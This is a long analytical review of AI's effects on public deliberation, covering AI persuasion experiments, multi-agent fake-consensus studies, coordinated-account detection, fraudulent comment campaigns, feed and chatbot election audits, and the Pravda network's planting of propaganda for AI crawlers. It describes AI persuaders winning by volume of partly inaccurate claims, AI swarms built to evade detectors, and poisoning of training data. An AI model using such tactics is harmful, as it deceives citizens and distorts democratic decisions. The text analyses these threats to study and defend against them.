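### AI against expert persuaders

Much better evidence exists on conversations between one person and an AI that openly argues for a position. In four experiments for the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied attempts to persuade 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the first three, participants rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. Participants were not told whether their partner was an AI or a human.

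The AI outperformed every human group, beating ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters, who included four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had picked the topics and prepared for weeks. Coaching from the same AI narrowed their gap, but it disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater.

This suggests that the AI was more persuasive because it made more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

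Group decisions differ from the experiment in several ways. Nobody else was present in the experiment to object, but a councillor who repeats the AI's claims at a meeting will face colleagues who disagree. Rival campaigns may also each have an AI, and their effects could then partly cancel out. And an AI facilitator that writes two sentences a minute can't overwhelm people with facts.

Unlike a single persuader, the operator can bias a whole group in the same direction. If ten councillors prepare with different advisers, the advisers' biases may cancel out when the group votes, but averaging the councillors' views doesn't remove a bias they all got from the same assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues make a related point about suppliers, who could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access.

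A change of opinion alone doesn't show manipulation. *DeliberationBench* (2026) found that 4,088 conversations with language models shifted people's views in much the same way as deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue with balanced information. It would be more suspicious if a model shifted views in a different direction than balanced discussion does.

### A majority that isn't there

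An operator can also influence people by misrepresenting what everyone else thinks. Laboratory studies have often found that people move towards a view that appears to have wide support, and AI makes such support easy to fake. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) placed 127 people, one at a time, in a group chat with three AI agents. In one version, all three agents opposed the participant from the start. In another, two agents began by agreeing with the participant, then changed sides one after the other.

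*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) helps to explain why people go along with an AI. Participants in mixed groups resisted expressions they thought came from an AI but adopted expressions close to the group's norm. Among groups with many agents, people were most willing to adopt the AI's expressions where they were least satisfied with the result. A count of stated views would therefore have overestimated how much people liked the outcome.

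Telling people that a crowd is artificial may not stop them from following it. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, participants played a game that rewards being in the minority, so following the crowd is a mistake. About 30% followed it anyway, and those who knew that the other players were bots behaved no differently. This was a game with payoffs, and people may be more independent about their political opinions.

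### How large the effects are, and how long they last

| Study | Outcome | Sample | Duration | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased autocomplete (Particle.news) | Attitude, 1–5 | 2,582 people | One writing task | About 0.5 points |
| Parisi and colleagues | Money for one charity | 675 people in 225 groups | 5-minute chats | −5.5 and −3.8 percentage points |
| Alsobay | City chosen | 1,475 people in 281 groups | One discussion | None significant |
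| Hackenburg and colleagues | Attitude, 0–100 | 2,782 people surveyed again | About 14 minutes | 12.9 points at once, 1.9 after 5–10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Share of £1 donated | 2,888 people | About 10 minutes | 21.3 percentage points at once, none detectable after 4.5 months |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | Simulated opinion | No people | 100 steps | Up to 8.9 times the one-off slant |

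These experiments may overstate the effect of a slanted AI in practice, because the tasks were short and people were paid to concentrate on them. Few residents would otherwise spend 14 minutes debating a bus depot with a chatbot. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 85% of the effect on attitudes wore off within months. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but they did not test this.

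Small shifts can decide close votes. Suppose 10,000 residents are choosing between a library and a car park, and the library leads by 51% to 49%, or 5,100 votes to 4,900. If a 2-point shift moves 200 people to the other side, the car park wins by 5,100 to 4,900. Even 101 people switching would be enough. If the library had started at 55%, the same 2-point shift would leave it at 53%, and it would still win.

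The effect of a 2-point shift in attitudes on a vote depends on how many people were close to switching sides. Suppose people vote for the car park if they rate it above 50 out of 100. Raising every rating by 2 points changes the votes only of people who rated it between 48 and 50. If ratings are spread evenly over the scale, that is 2% of voters, or 200 people, which is more than enough to reverse the result. But if most people love or hate the car park, almost nobody switches.

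The outcome also depends on when voters talk to the AI and how many do. If a quarter of them talk to a slanted AI months before the vote, a remaining effect of 1.9 points changes only about 50 votes, and the library still wins. If they talk to it on the day of the vote, an effect of 12.9 points changes about 320 votes, and the library loses. The objection is therefore strong for a year-long election campaign, but much weaker for a council that reads an AI summary and votes the same evening.

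Small slants are also hard to prove. If the share that groups give to a charity typically varies by 20 points, reliably detecting a 5.5-point shift takes about 210 groups with the facilitator and 210 without. Detecting a 2-point shift takes about 1,600 of each. Testing the AI's outputs takes far fewer resources. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this with Grok, running it many times on balanced sets of comments and removing one instruction at a time. They could do so because X had published the instructions, but the city's supplier might refuse to publish its own.

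## Detecting coordinated accounts and manufactured comments

A city can test a summariser for slant by running it again on comments the city chooses, but it can't repeat residents' behaviour in the same way. To find out whether 141 of its 5,000 comments came from a single source, it has to examine what the accounts did. Most detection methods look for accounts that behave too much alike.

### From traces to clusters

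Older tools examined accounts one at a time for signs of automation. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) compares accounts with one another instead, and shows that coordinated accounts aren't necessarily bots. If someone pays twenty people to post the same slogan, each will pass a bot test.

The analyst first chooses which traces, or recorded actions, to compare across accounts. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) uses five: the accounts a user reposts, and the hashtags, links, words and images in the user's posts.

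The next step is to score how alike each pair of accounts is. A common score is cosine similarity, which is 0 if two accounts have no links in common and 1 if they posted the same links in the same proportions. If two accounts each posted 20 different links and five match, the score is 5/20, or 0.25.

The analyst then needs a threshold for connecting two accounts, which depends on how often independent users match by accident. Suppose 10,000 strangers each post 20 links, picked at random from a list of 10,000. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of users, about 380 will share at least three links by chance, but only about three will share four or more. A threshold of three would therefore connect hundreds of strangers, while a pair with five matches is worth investigating. Accidental matches are more common among real users, because thousands of them may post the same front-page story. Sharing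 a rare link is therefore better evidence of coordination than sharing a popular one.

Researchers often keep only the most similar pairs of accounts. The 2026 study of X kept the top 0.001% for each trace. Its 49,333 accounts form about 1.2 billion possible pairs, so this leaves at most about 12,000 per trace. This kind of cut-off is simple, but it selects pairs even if nobody is coordinating.

Someone therefore has to inspect what remains. The researchers merged the five networks and checked the larger clusters by hand to see what each was promoting. At this stage a person can recognise a fan club or a trade union, which is impossible to distinguish from a paid campaign by similarity score alone.

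### How often detectors are wrong

Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are coordinated, and recall is the share of coordinated accounts that the detector flags.

*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) found that precision depends heavily on how the analyst trims the network. Keeping accounts that resemble many other well-connected accounts, instead of keeping the most similar pairs, raised precision by an average of 0.42, with about the same recall. Shared links exposed Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan campaigns but worked poorly on Cuban and Iranian ones, so the paper recommends combining them with other traces of coordination.

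*Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) applies both kinds of trimming. It tries many combinations of thresholds to find those that leave only dense clusters, on the assumption that coordinated accounts are closely tied to one another. In a test on data from 26 known campaigns and a control group of ordinary users, more than 90% of the accounts it flagged were coordinated (precision), but it found only about 10% of the coordinated accounts (recall).

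The low recall was deliberate. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) uses similarly strict criteria to avoid accusing legitimate users. This makes sense for researchers who want to publish a list of suspects. But if a city ran such a detector and found nothing, that would be weak evidence that no accounts were coordinated.

The error rates are uncertain because nobody has a complete list of coordinated accounts. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) tested its method against campaigns that Twitter had identified. If the method found a real campaign that Twitter had missed, the test counted it as a false alarm. The measured recall may be too high, since the campaigns that Twitter caught were probably easier to catch.

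Democracy Reporting International, which monitors elections, says in its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* that it reported 482 suspicious TikTok accounts during three European elections in 2025, including Romania's. TikTok removed 394 of them, or 82%. These removals reflect TikTok's judgement under its own rules, and they don't establish that the other 88 accounts were genuine.

### Why most alarms can be false

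Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if coordinated accounts are rare. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5,000 are coordinated. A detector that flags 90% of the coordinated accounts and 1% of the others would flag 4,500 coordinated accounts and 9,950 others, so about 69% of its flags would be false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
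| Coordinated | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Independent | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,500 of the 14,450 flagged accounts, or 31%, are coordinated. If the platform deleted every flagged account, it would silence more than two real people for each fake account it removed.

For the same reason, a detector's precision in a test may not hold on a real platform. Suppose a detector has 90% precision and 10% recall on test data split evenly between coordinated and independent accounts. It therefore flags about 1.1% of the independent accounts. On the platform above, it would flag 500 coordinated accounts and about 11,000 independent ones, so its precision would fall to about 4%. Anyone buying a detector should ask for its false-alarm rate among independent accounts and the mix of accounts in the test.

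A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the platform checks the 14,450 flagged accounts for another trace, using a test with the same error rates. Both tests would flag about 4,050 coordinated accounts and 100 independent ones, so 98% of the accounts still flagged would be coordinated. But mistakes are often related. The 700 bus drivers who send their union's template on the same evening will match in wording and timing, and probably in any other trace the city checks. This is a good reason to treat a flag as grounds for asking people questions and not for deleting their comments.

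### Personas that do not copy each other

These methods depend on similarities between accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI will let attackers avoid such similarities. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. Each persona could write its own messages in local slang and post at irregular hours. Few pairs of accounts would then look improbably similar, and communities that normally disagree could appear to agree.

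This is convincing for wording and timing, but less so for traces that an attacker can't vary without giving up the goal. For example, accounts that exist to promote one website eventually have to link to it. That won't help the city much, because the developer's fake comments only have to praise the car park, and its real supporters praise it too.

AI agents tend to write alike even for different users, as they did on HABERMOLT, so making the comments varied also takes some effort. A careful attacker would notice the similarity and correct it, but uncorrected comments might be easier to detect than those written by twenty paid humans.

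Schroeder and colleagues mostly forecast what could happen, and they present the harms as conditional. The observed cases they cite are more limited. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network has copied articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect them as training data. Neither case fits the definition of a swarm, and existing methods detect the kind of copying the Pravda network relies on.

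It is also uncertain how much a swarm would achieve. Schroeder and colleagues note that in Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. They suggest that AI could overcome the limits of campaigns run by hand. AI could certainly produce more posts at lower cost, but if the earlier campaign failed because it mostly reached people who already agreed with it, more posts wouldn't help unless AI were also better at reaching everyone else. I find the forecast more worrying for consultations than for elections, because a swarm can submit comments to a consultation itself, without having to persuade anybody.

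Schroeder and colleagues propose several defences, and their aim is to make attacks more expensive, since they don't expect to prevent them altogether:

- Platforms would scan constantly for unusual coordination, submit their detectors to public audit and test them on simulated swarms.
- Users could switch on "AI shields", which would label or hide posts that probably come from a swarm.
- Companies would have to disclose when they flag an account for coordination, with a way to correct mistakes.
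- Platforms would pay nothing for content spread by swarms and would publish audited figures on bot traffic.
- Stronger identity signals, regular re-verification and small subscription fees would make accounts more expensive to run.

They also want an observatory to pool evidence from different countries.

Constant scanning suffers from the base-rate problem. Schroeder and colleagues accept that genuine grassroots campaigns also come in bursts, and expect attackers to train swarms to imitate them. They also warn that swarms could file false reports to make the shields hide honest opponents, and that governments could use badly written rules to punish platforms selectively. Fees avoid these problems because nobody has to identify a swarm, but they work only against large attacks. A fee of £1 per account would cost an attacker with 100,000 accounts £100,000, but would add only £141 to the car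 park developer's costs.

### The net neutrality comments of 2017

Attackers were producing millions of fake comments before language models could write them. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, repealed its net neutrality rules. These had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies for faster access to consumers. The FCC received more than 22 million comments on the repeal, and the New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

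A 2019 BuzzFeed News investigation examined millions of the comments, and the Attorney General's report of May 2021 reached similar findings, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*. A 2021 essay on Schneier on Security argued that investigators detected the fraud only because it was relatively crude, and predicted that AI would make fake comments look genuine.

Investigators found that the broadband industry spent $4.2 million on a campaign for the repeal, run through a nonprofit called Broadband for America. The campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect the details of possible customers, to attract real supporters with gift cards and prize draws. Nearly all of them made up the responses instead (Common Dreams, 2021). The campaign produced 8.5 million fake comments, less than half of the 18 million, at an average cost of about 49 cents each.

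Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits. According to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*, investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Law&Crime reported that the Attorney General's office therefore did not find that the companies or their lobbying firm had broken New York law, although it said their conduct raised serious concerns. Clients can apparently avoid liability for fraud they benefit from if they pay for signatures without asking where they come from.

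The repeal went ahead, and it was still in place when the report came out more than three years later. The report said that many of the fake comments had provided "cover" for the repeal, which is a weaker claim than saying they caused it. The published findings don't establish how the commissioners would have voted without the fake comments.

### The Southern California air-quality rules

The agency itself noticed something odd about the comments on the fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. Items on its agenda usually attract fewer than ten comments, but this one attracted more than 20,000. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that several messages that appeared to be from different people had come from the same CiviClick email address. Planning Magazine reported that an internal review of language patterns and metadata (details such as the sender's address)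 also made staff suspicious.

The consultant, Matt Klink, took credit for the campaign in a sponsored trade-magazine article in August 2025. Reporters then obtained the agency's records, and the Los Angeles Times published the story the following February as *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). Without the article and the records requests, the public might never have learned who was behind the emails.

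The agency contacted 172 people to check whether they had sent the comments submitted in their names. Five answered, and three of them said they had not. The number of false comments among the 172 could therefore be anywhere from 3 (1.7%), if everyone who didn't answer had sent their comment, to 170 (99%), if none of them had. If the 172 were typical, even the lower figure would mean about 350 false comments in the whole batch. A more precise estimate requires a guess about the people who didn't answer.

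CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested that the three might have forgotten after nearly a year. That is possible, and is a reason to check comments in the week they arrive. He said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people from the company's database, but would not explain how it had generated the comments, citing confidentiality. He also denied that AI had written the letters, and the agency never established that it had.

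The emailed comments may have decided the vote, but nobody has shown that they did. The board voted 7–5 against the rules, so two members would have had to switch sides for them to pass. It then sent the rules back to a committee, with no date for another vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said that CiviClick had "made the ultimate difference", but he runs campaigns for a living and has a reason to exaggerate. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and one board member said she was voting against them because they would raise the price of appliances.

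A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten people said they had not written letters sent in their names against another set of heating rules. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the group behind the campaign, which denied using AI, received $150,000 from Chevron and claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying the rules.

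California's legislature responded in August 2026 by passing Senate Bill 1159, which was due to go to the governor in September. The bill would prohibit knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency, and agencies would not have to treat messages from bots as if they came from people. Residents could still use a chatbot to improve a letter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026).

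If Clevinger is right that no AI wrote the letters, the bill's ban on using AI to impersonate people might not have covered the case that prompted it. A rule based on the named person's consent would apply whether or not AI wrote the letters. CiviClick supports the bill and says it already complies.

### What the remedies cost honest people

The least burdensome remedy is a confirmation email, which takes an honest person a few seconds to answer. New Mexico's environment department introduced one in August 2026, after reports that about 42 of more than 17,500 comments on permits for a data centre might be fraudulent. When a comment includes an email address, the department now emails that address and asks the recipient either to confirm the comment or to report that they didn't send it, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports*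 (2026). This helps when an attacker uses someone's real address, but if the attacker gives someone else's name with a new address, the confirmation goes to the attacker.

Identity checks are harder to get around. The city could require each commenter to log in with an account tied to the register of residents, which would stop the developer from inventing people. But some residents lack the right documents, and a tenant may not want to criticise her landlord under her own name. Suppose 2,000 renters and 3,000 homeowners would otherwise comment, and the check deters 10% of the renters and 2% of the homeowners. The city would keep out 141 fake commenters but lose 260 real ones, and renters would make up a smaller share of the rest. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how large an attack the city expects.

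Proof of personhood is a credential meant to show that its holder is a real person who hasn't already registered, without revealing who they are. This would suit the tenant, and it would have made millions of invented comments to the FCC much harder to submit. Schroeder and colleagues favour verified but anonymous posting but don't regard it as a complete solution. Millions of people online have no identification, biometric checks such as eye scans create privacy risks of their own, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Some authority also has to issue the credentials, and Douceur's result on fake accounts explains why this is hard to avoid. The credential also wouldn't prevent the developer from paying 141 real residents to paste in his text.

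With random sampling, the city doesn't need to detect fakes. It could draw 400 names from the register and ask those people what they want. The developer can't volunteer for the sample, and X now relies partly on ratings from invited contributors for the same reason. If everyone answered, the result would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points. But residents who care about the depot may not be drawn, and people who are drawn may ignore the invitation. The air-quality agency got replies from only 3% of those it contacted, and at that rate the city would have to write to nearly 14,000 people to hear from 400. A proper survey with reminders would probably get a higher response rate, but those who respond may still differ from those who don't.

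The remaining option is to weigh arguments instead of counting comments. US agencies must consider the comments they receive, but rulemaking isn't a vote. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* contends that much of the outrage over the FCC comments was overwrought because people misunderstood this. On that view, fake comments are bad, but a million copies of an argument should carry no more weight than one. The developer's 141 comments would then gain him nothing unless they added something new.

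This deprives honest people of the influence that comes from numbers. The 700 bus drivers would count as one argument, and a resident who can't write a persuasive letter would lose out to a company that can hire someone to write one. It also assumes that decision-makers will ignore how many comments they receive. Elected politicians may find this difficult, since the number of angry constituents matters to them even if it legally shouldn't.

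AI weakens this defence too, because a program that can write 700 versions of one argument can also invent 700 different arguments, which somebody has to read. Comments can also describe made-up experiences. A letter from a pensioner who says she can't afford a new heater is evidence only if she exists, so an agency that weighs such letters still needs to check the ones it relies on, though this is much less work than verifying 20,000 senders. For the bus depot, I would read the comments for arguments, check the factual claims that might change the decision, and use a random sample to find out how many residents want a car park.

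## Outside audits of feeds and chatbots during elections

Much of what influences voters in a national election is in feeds and chatbot answers that private companies control. Researchers can study these in several ways without the companies' help, but the methods differ in which causal conclusions they support.

### Looking in from outside

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) explains that scripts can run the test accounts in a sock-puppet audit. The advantage of such an audit is that auditors control how the accounts differ. If two groups of accounts differ only in the party they follow, a consistent difference between their feeds must come from that. But the comparison doesn't show whether the algorithm favours a party, because a feed also depends on what people post. If 70% of political videos support one candidate, a feed that picked videos at random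 would look heavily biased towards her.

Training test accounts takes care. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers gave 25 TikTok accounts political leanings, using left-wing and right-wing channels of similar popularity so that they wouldn't confuse the effects of popularity with those of politics. They then checked whether the accounts' recommendations reflected those leanings. Because TikTok videos play automatically and watching one can change later recommendations, the researchers had to collect the recommendations without triggering a "watch".

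Real users can also donate their data, for example by requesting their records from a platform under European privacy law and passing them to researchers. In a related method, called a crowd-sourced audit, volunteers let researchers record what a site shows them. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) used this method to measure election misinformation in volunteers' YouTube searches and recommendations. Both methods record what people saw but not why they saw it. If a user's feed is full of one candidate, the feed may be biased, or the user may have watched many videos about her.

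Scraping means using software to copy public pages in bulk. The copied posts provide the baseline that a sock-puppet audit lacks, but they don't show who saw them. With a chatbot, auditors can ask the same question many times, changing one word or one detail about the user. These tests can show what changes the answer, but not whether voters ask such questions or believe the replies.

To find out how a feed affects people, researchers have to change it. A browser extension can reorder the posts on a page before the user sees them, and researchers can randomly assign each user an order.

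### Changing what people see

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reranked users' feeds on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 users agreed to run an extension for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up or down the feed. On a 100-point scale, people who saw fewer of these posts became about two points warmer towards the other party, while those who saw more became about two points colder.

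The experiment assigned feeds at random, so the posts caused the change. But it measured feelings, not votes. It also compared X's usual feed with altered versions of it, so it doesn't establish that X's algorithm makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would. EDRi's *How recommender algorithms threaten election integrity* (2026), an article from a network of digital-rights groups, therefore overstates the findings when it calls the study some of the clearest evidence that algorithms worsen polarisation and directly shape election results.

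The 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues compared X's algorithm with a chronological feed and found a shift in political priorities but not in party loyalty. It used a setting that X already offered. A browser extension lets researchers test a feed that the company has never built, but it can't reach people who use the phone app.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had been almost unknown a few weeks earlier, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) summarises allegations by journalists and Romanian intelligence agencies about his rise on TikTok. They alleged that a coordinated network had produced fake engagement, that at least one undisclosed influencer campaign had promoted an unnamed "ideal" candidate, and that supporters had amplified political content with the coins and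 gifts that viewers send during livestreams.

On 26 November, Romania's broadcasting regulator complained to the European Commission and asked for a meeting with the platforms. Slovakia, Austria and several other countries had held or requested such meetings before their elections, according to *România a cerut târziu reuniune cu giganții IT, prin intermediul CE* (Lefterescu, 2026). In December, the Constitutional Court annulled the election before the second round, reasoning that one candidate had manipulated digital technologies and that his extra exposure had reduced the other candidates' exposure in direct proportion.

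Some of the allegations have support. TikTok itself reported that a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, had tried to promote Georgescu and a party called AUR by mass-posting comments, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). EDMO's *Analysis of social media presence of Romanian presidential candidates* mentions a roughly similar number, 25,000 accounts, in an alleged €1 million operation. But TikTok dates the activity to December 2024, after the first round, so its report doesn't establish what the accounts did before people voted. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, also concluded that somebody had manipulated TikTok's algorithm in Georgescu's favour (BTA's *French Report Looks into Manipulation of Social Media Algorithms*).

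None of this evidence measures how many votes the campaign won. It also doesn't show whether TikTok's algorithm favoured Georgescu or would have promoted anyone whose videos attracted that many comments. To tell which, an investigator would need TikTok's records of who saw his videos and what caused the algorithm to recommend them.

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks, including those to elections. Investigators are examining TikTok's recommendation system, its handling of coordinated manipulation and political advertising, and whether it adequately accounted for Romania's language and circumstances. Almost two years later the case was still open, and the Commission was also drawing on evidence from later elections, according to Gândul's *TikTok riscă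 o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România*. TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

In a separate case, the Commission announced on 6 November 2026 its preliminary view that TikTok's feed can draw users into spirals of harmful content. That case concerns mental health, not elections, according to Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026).

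### Four phones in the repeat election

Fake accounts were still a problem when Romania voted again in May 2025. Democracy Reporting International's *Report March 2026* (2026) counts 323 suspect TikTok accounts that impersonated political figures, and 35.2% of them supported Georgescu, who was not a candidate.

The Romanian digital-rights group ApTI studied what Facebook, Instagram and TikTok recommended during this election. In *Cine, ce vede?*, Ștefănescu explains that four volunteers each took a phone with factory settings, a new SIM card and a new email address, and opened accounts on all three platforms. Three posed as adults and followed only the official accounts of the 11 candidates. The fourth posed as a 16-year-old boy and followed only gaming and educational accounts. From 28 April to 18 May, each volunteer spent 30 minutes a day on each platform, without liking, sharing or commenting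 on anything.

The report's main conclusion is that users' stated interests carry little weight, because the adults saw about as many political posts from personal accounts as from the candidates they followed. But this average hides large differences between the feeds:

| Feed | Political posts | From candidates' accounts | From personal accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram Home | 2,306 | 83% | 10% |
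| Facebook | 2,258 | 51% | 29% |
| TikTok | 3,350 | 17% | 52% |
| Instagram Reels | 1,570 | 2% | 45% |
| All | 9,484 | 39% | 35% |

Instagram's Home feed mostly showed the candidates that the volunteers followed, while Reels rarely showed them. Reels carries only video, so this may partly reflect what candidates posted.

The adults saw 944 posts from Nicușor Dan, who went on to win, and 358 from George Simion, his opponent in the second round. Nearly all of the gap comes from Instagram Home, where they saw 614 posts from Dan and 34 from Simion. On the other feeds combined, they saw 330 from Dan and 324 from Simion. Without knowing how often each man posted on Instagram, it is impossible to tell whether its algorithm favoured Dan or he used it more.

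The study also doesn't establish that the algorithms amplified polarising messages, because it has no sample of all available posts to compare with the feeds. Only 10–14% of the political messages were neither for nor against a candidate, but most political posts in the last weeks of a campaign probably take a side.

During the two-day silence around each vote, when Romanian law bans campaigning, political posts kept appearing at about the same rate as on the day before. This is a stronger finding, because showing that the platforms did not reduce political content for these accounts doesn't require knowing which posts the feeds had to choose from.

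The supposed 16-year-old received no political posts on Facebook or Reels, but on TikTok they made up over 80% of the feed on 17 May. (EDRi's article gives 80% for the whole silence period.) This is alarming, but it comes from one account. The volunteer also had to write down details of the posts. If this kept political videos on the screen slightly longer, TikTok's algorithm may have treated the extra time as interest, since it relies heavily on viewing time, according to the Commission's preliminary findings.

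The volunteers didn't record which posts they had already seen, so the same post could count several times. Each entry may also have been duplicated, since every count in the report's tables is even, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. If so, the true totals are half as large, but the percentages stay the same.

Another audit used simulated users aged 18 to 24 in Finland, France and Romania, who saw 1,719 political posts on TikTok, Instagram and X. According to Romania Insider's *Study*, they generally saw more right-wing content than left-wing or centrist content, even when they had shown an interest in left-wing politics, although Romania was an exception. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) reports a rightward tilt in the United States too. These patterns are worth investigating, but they don't show on their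 own whether a company intended them.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Voting advice is easier to audit than a feed because the auditor can decide the right answer in advance. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested four chatbots this way. It used two established online voting aids to create fictional voters whose opinions matched those of particular parties, then asked the chatbots which party suited each voter.

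In 56% of cases, the chatbots put either the PVV, a radical-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, first. One chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. If the invented voters had been spread evenly over 15 parties, those two should have come first in about 13% of cases. Some parties, such as the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even for voters who shared their positions exactly.

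This looks more like a tendency to reduce politics to its best-known left-wing and right-wing options than a plan to help two rival parties. Smaller parties could still lose votes. Suppose 100,000 people follow a chatbot's advice, and the Christian Democrats are the best match for 5,000 of them. If the chatbot recommends the party to only 500 of those 5,000, the party loses up to 4,500 votes without any tampering.

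A company can keep its chatbot from giving bad election advice by having it decline to answer questions about the election. When Democracy Reporting International tested six chatbots before Germany's 2025 election, only Gemini and Copilot consistently refused such questions, while others gave some false or partisan answers. Refusal also withholds harmless facts, such as the date of the vote, unless the chatbot directs people to an official source.

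Both tests used 2025 models, which companies have since updated or replaced, so the percentages don't apply to the chatbots of late 2026. The Dutch method would still work on these newer chatbots because it needs only invented voters and a list of party positions.

### Planted propaganda

Two 2025 audits of the Pravda network's influence on chatbots reached very different figures. The network consists of pro-Kremlin websites that seem to publish mainly for AI companies' web crawlers. In March, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about 33% of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) then tested four chatbots and found false claims in 5% of the answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%.

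The choice of questions accounts for much of the difference. NewsGuard selected 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked about each in three ways: neutrally, with a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as someone who wanted help producing misinformation. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 5% of its answers to neutral questions, 30% to leading ones and 65% to malicious ones. An audit that uses all three equally will report a rate of 33%, while one that asks only neutral questions will report 5%.

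The subject matters too. Many reliable sources cover a major battle, but an invented scandal in a small town may appear only on Pravda sites, so a chatbot that searches the web will find nothing else. Alyukov and colleagues call such gaps in reliable coverage data voids, and consider them a better explanation of their results than successful manipulation of the models. The two explanations overlap, since a propagandist can look for gaps and fill them, but if the problem is a data void, publishing a reliable article on the subject may help more than retraining the model.

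NewsGuard's figure helps estimate what a determined user could get out of a chatbot, or how it handles the network's own stories. The lower figure is probably closer to what a curious person would encounter, but neither measures how often voters see this propaganda. If one question in 1,000 touched on a Pravda story, a 33% failure rate would affect about one answer in 3,000. Finding the real rate would require a sample of the questions people ask, which the AI companies have.

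Neither audit proves that the planting caused the false answers, because the same claims circulate elsewhere. A better test would give the chatbot the same search results with and without the Pravda pages and compare the answers.

### A legal right to the data

The DSA was meant to make researchers less dependent on workarounds like these. Article 40(12) requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers access to publicly accessible data for studying risks to society in the EU. Article 40 also covers access to internal data, and the Commission set out the procedure in July 2025 (European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*). Internal data could help explain why the algorithm recommended what it did in Romania, which remains an open question.

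X has resisted giving researchers even the public data. In February 2025, Democracy Reporting International and the Society for Civil Rights, a German legal charity, sued X for data on Germany's upcoming election. Less than 72 hours later, a Berlin court ordered X to hand it over (Euronews, 2025). The court lifted the order after a hearing in May, when the election was over, so X never had to supply the data. The judges accepted that researchers could rely on the DSA in court, but found that the case wasn't urgent enough for an emergency ruling (heise online's *Data access for researchers*).

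The organisation sued again so that it could study foreign interference and bot networks in Hungary's election of 12 April 2026. On 17 February the Berlin Court of Appeal ordered X to provide access without quotas until 30 June (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). This time the researchers had 54 days before the vote. The ruling lets researchers enforce their right of access in court, but most research groups can't afford a lawsuit for every election.

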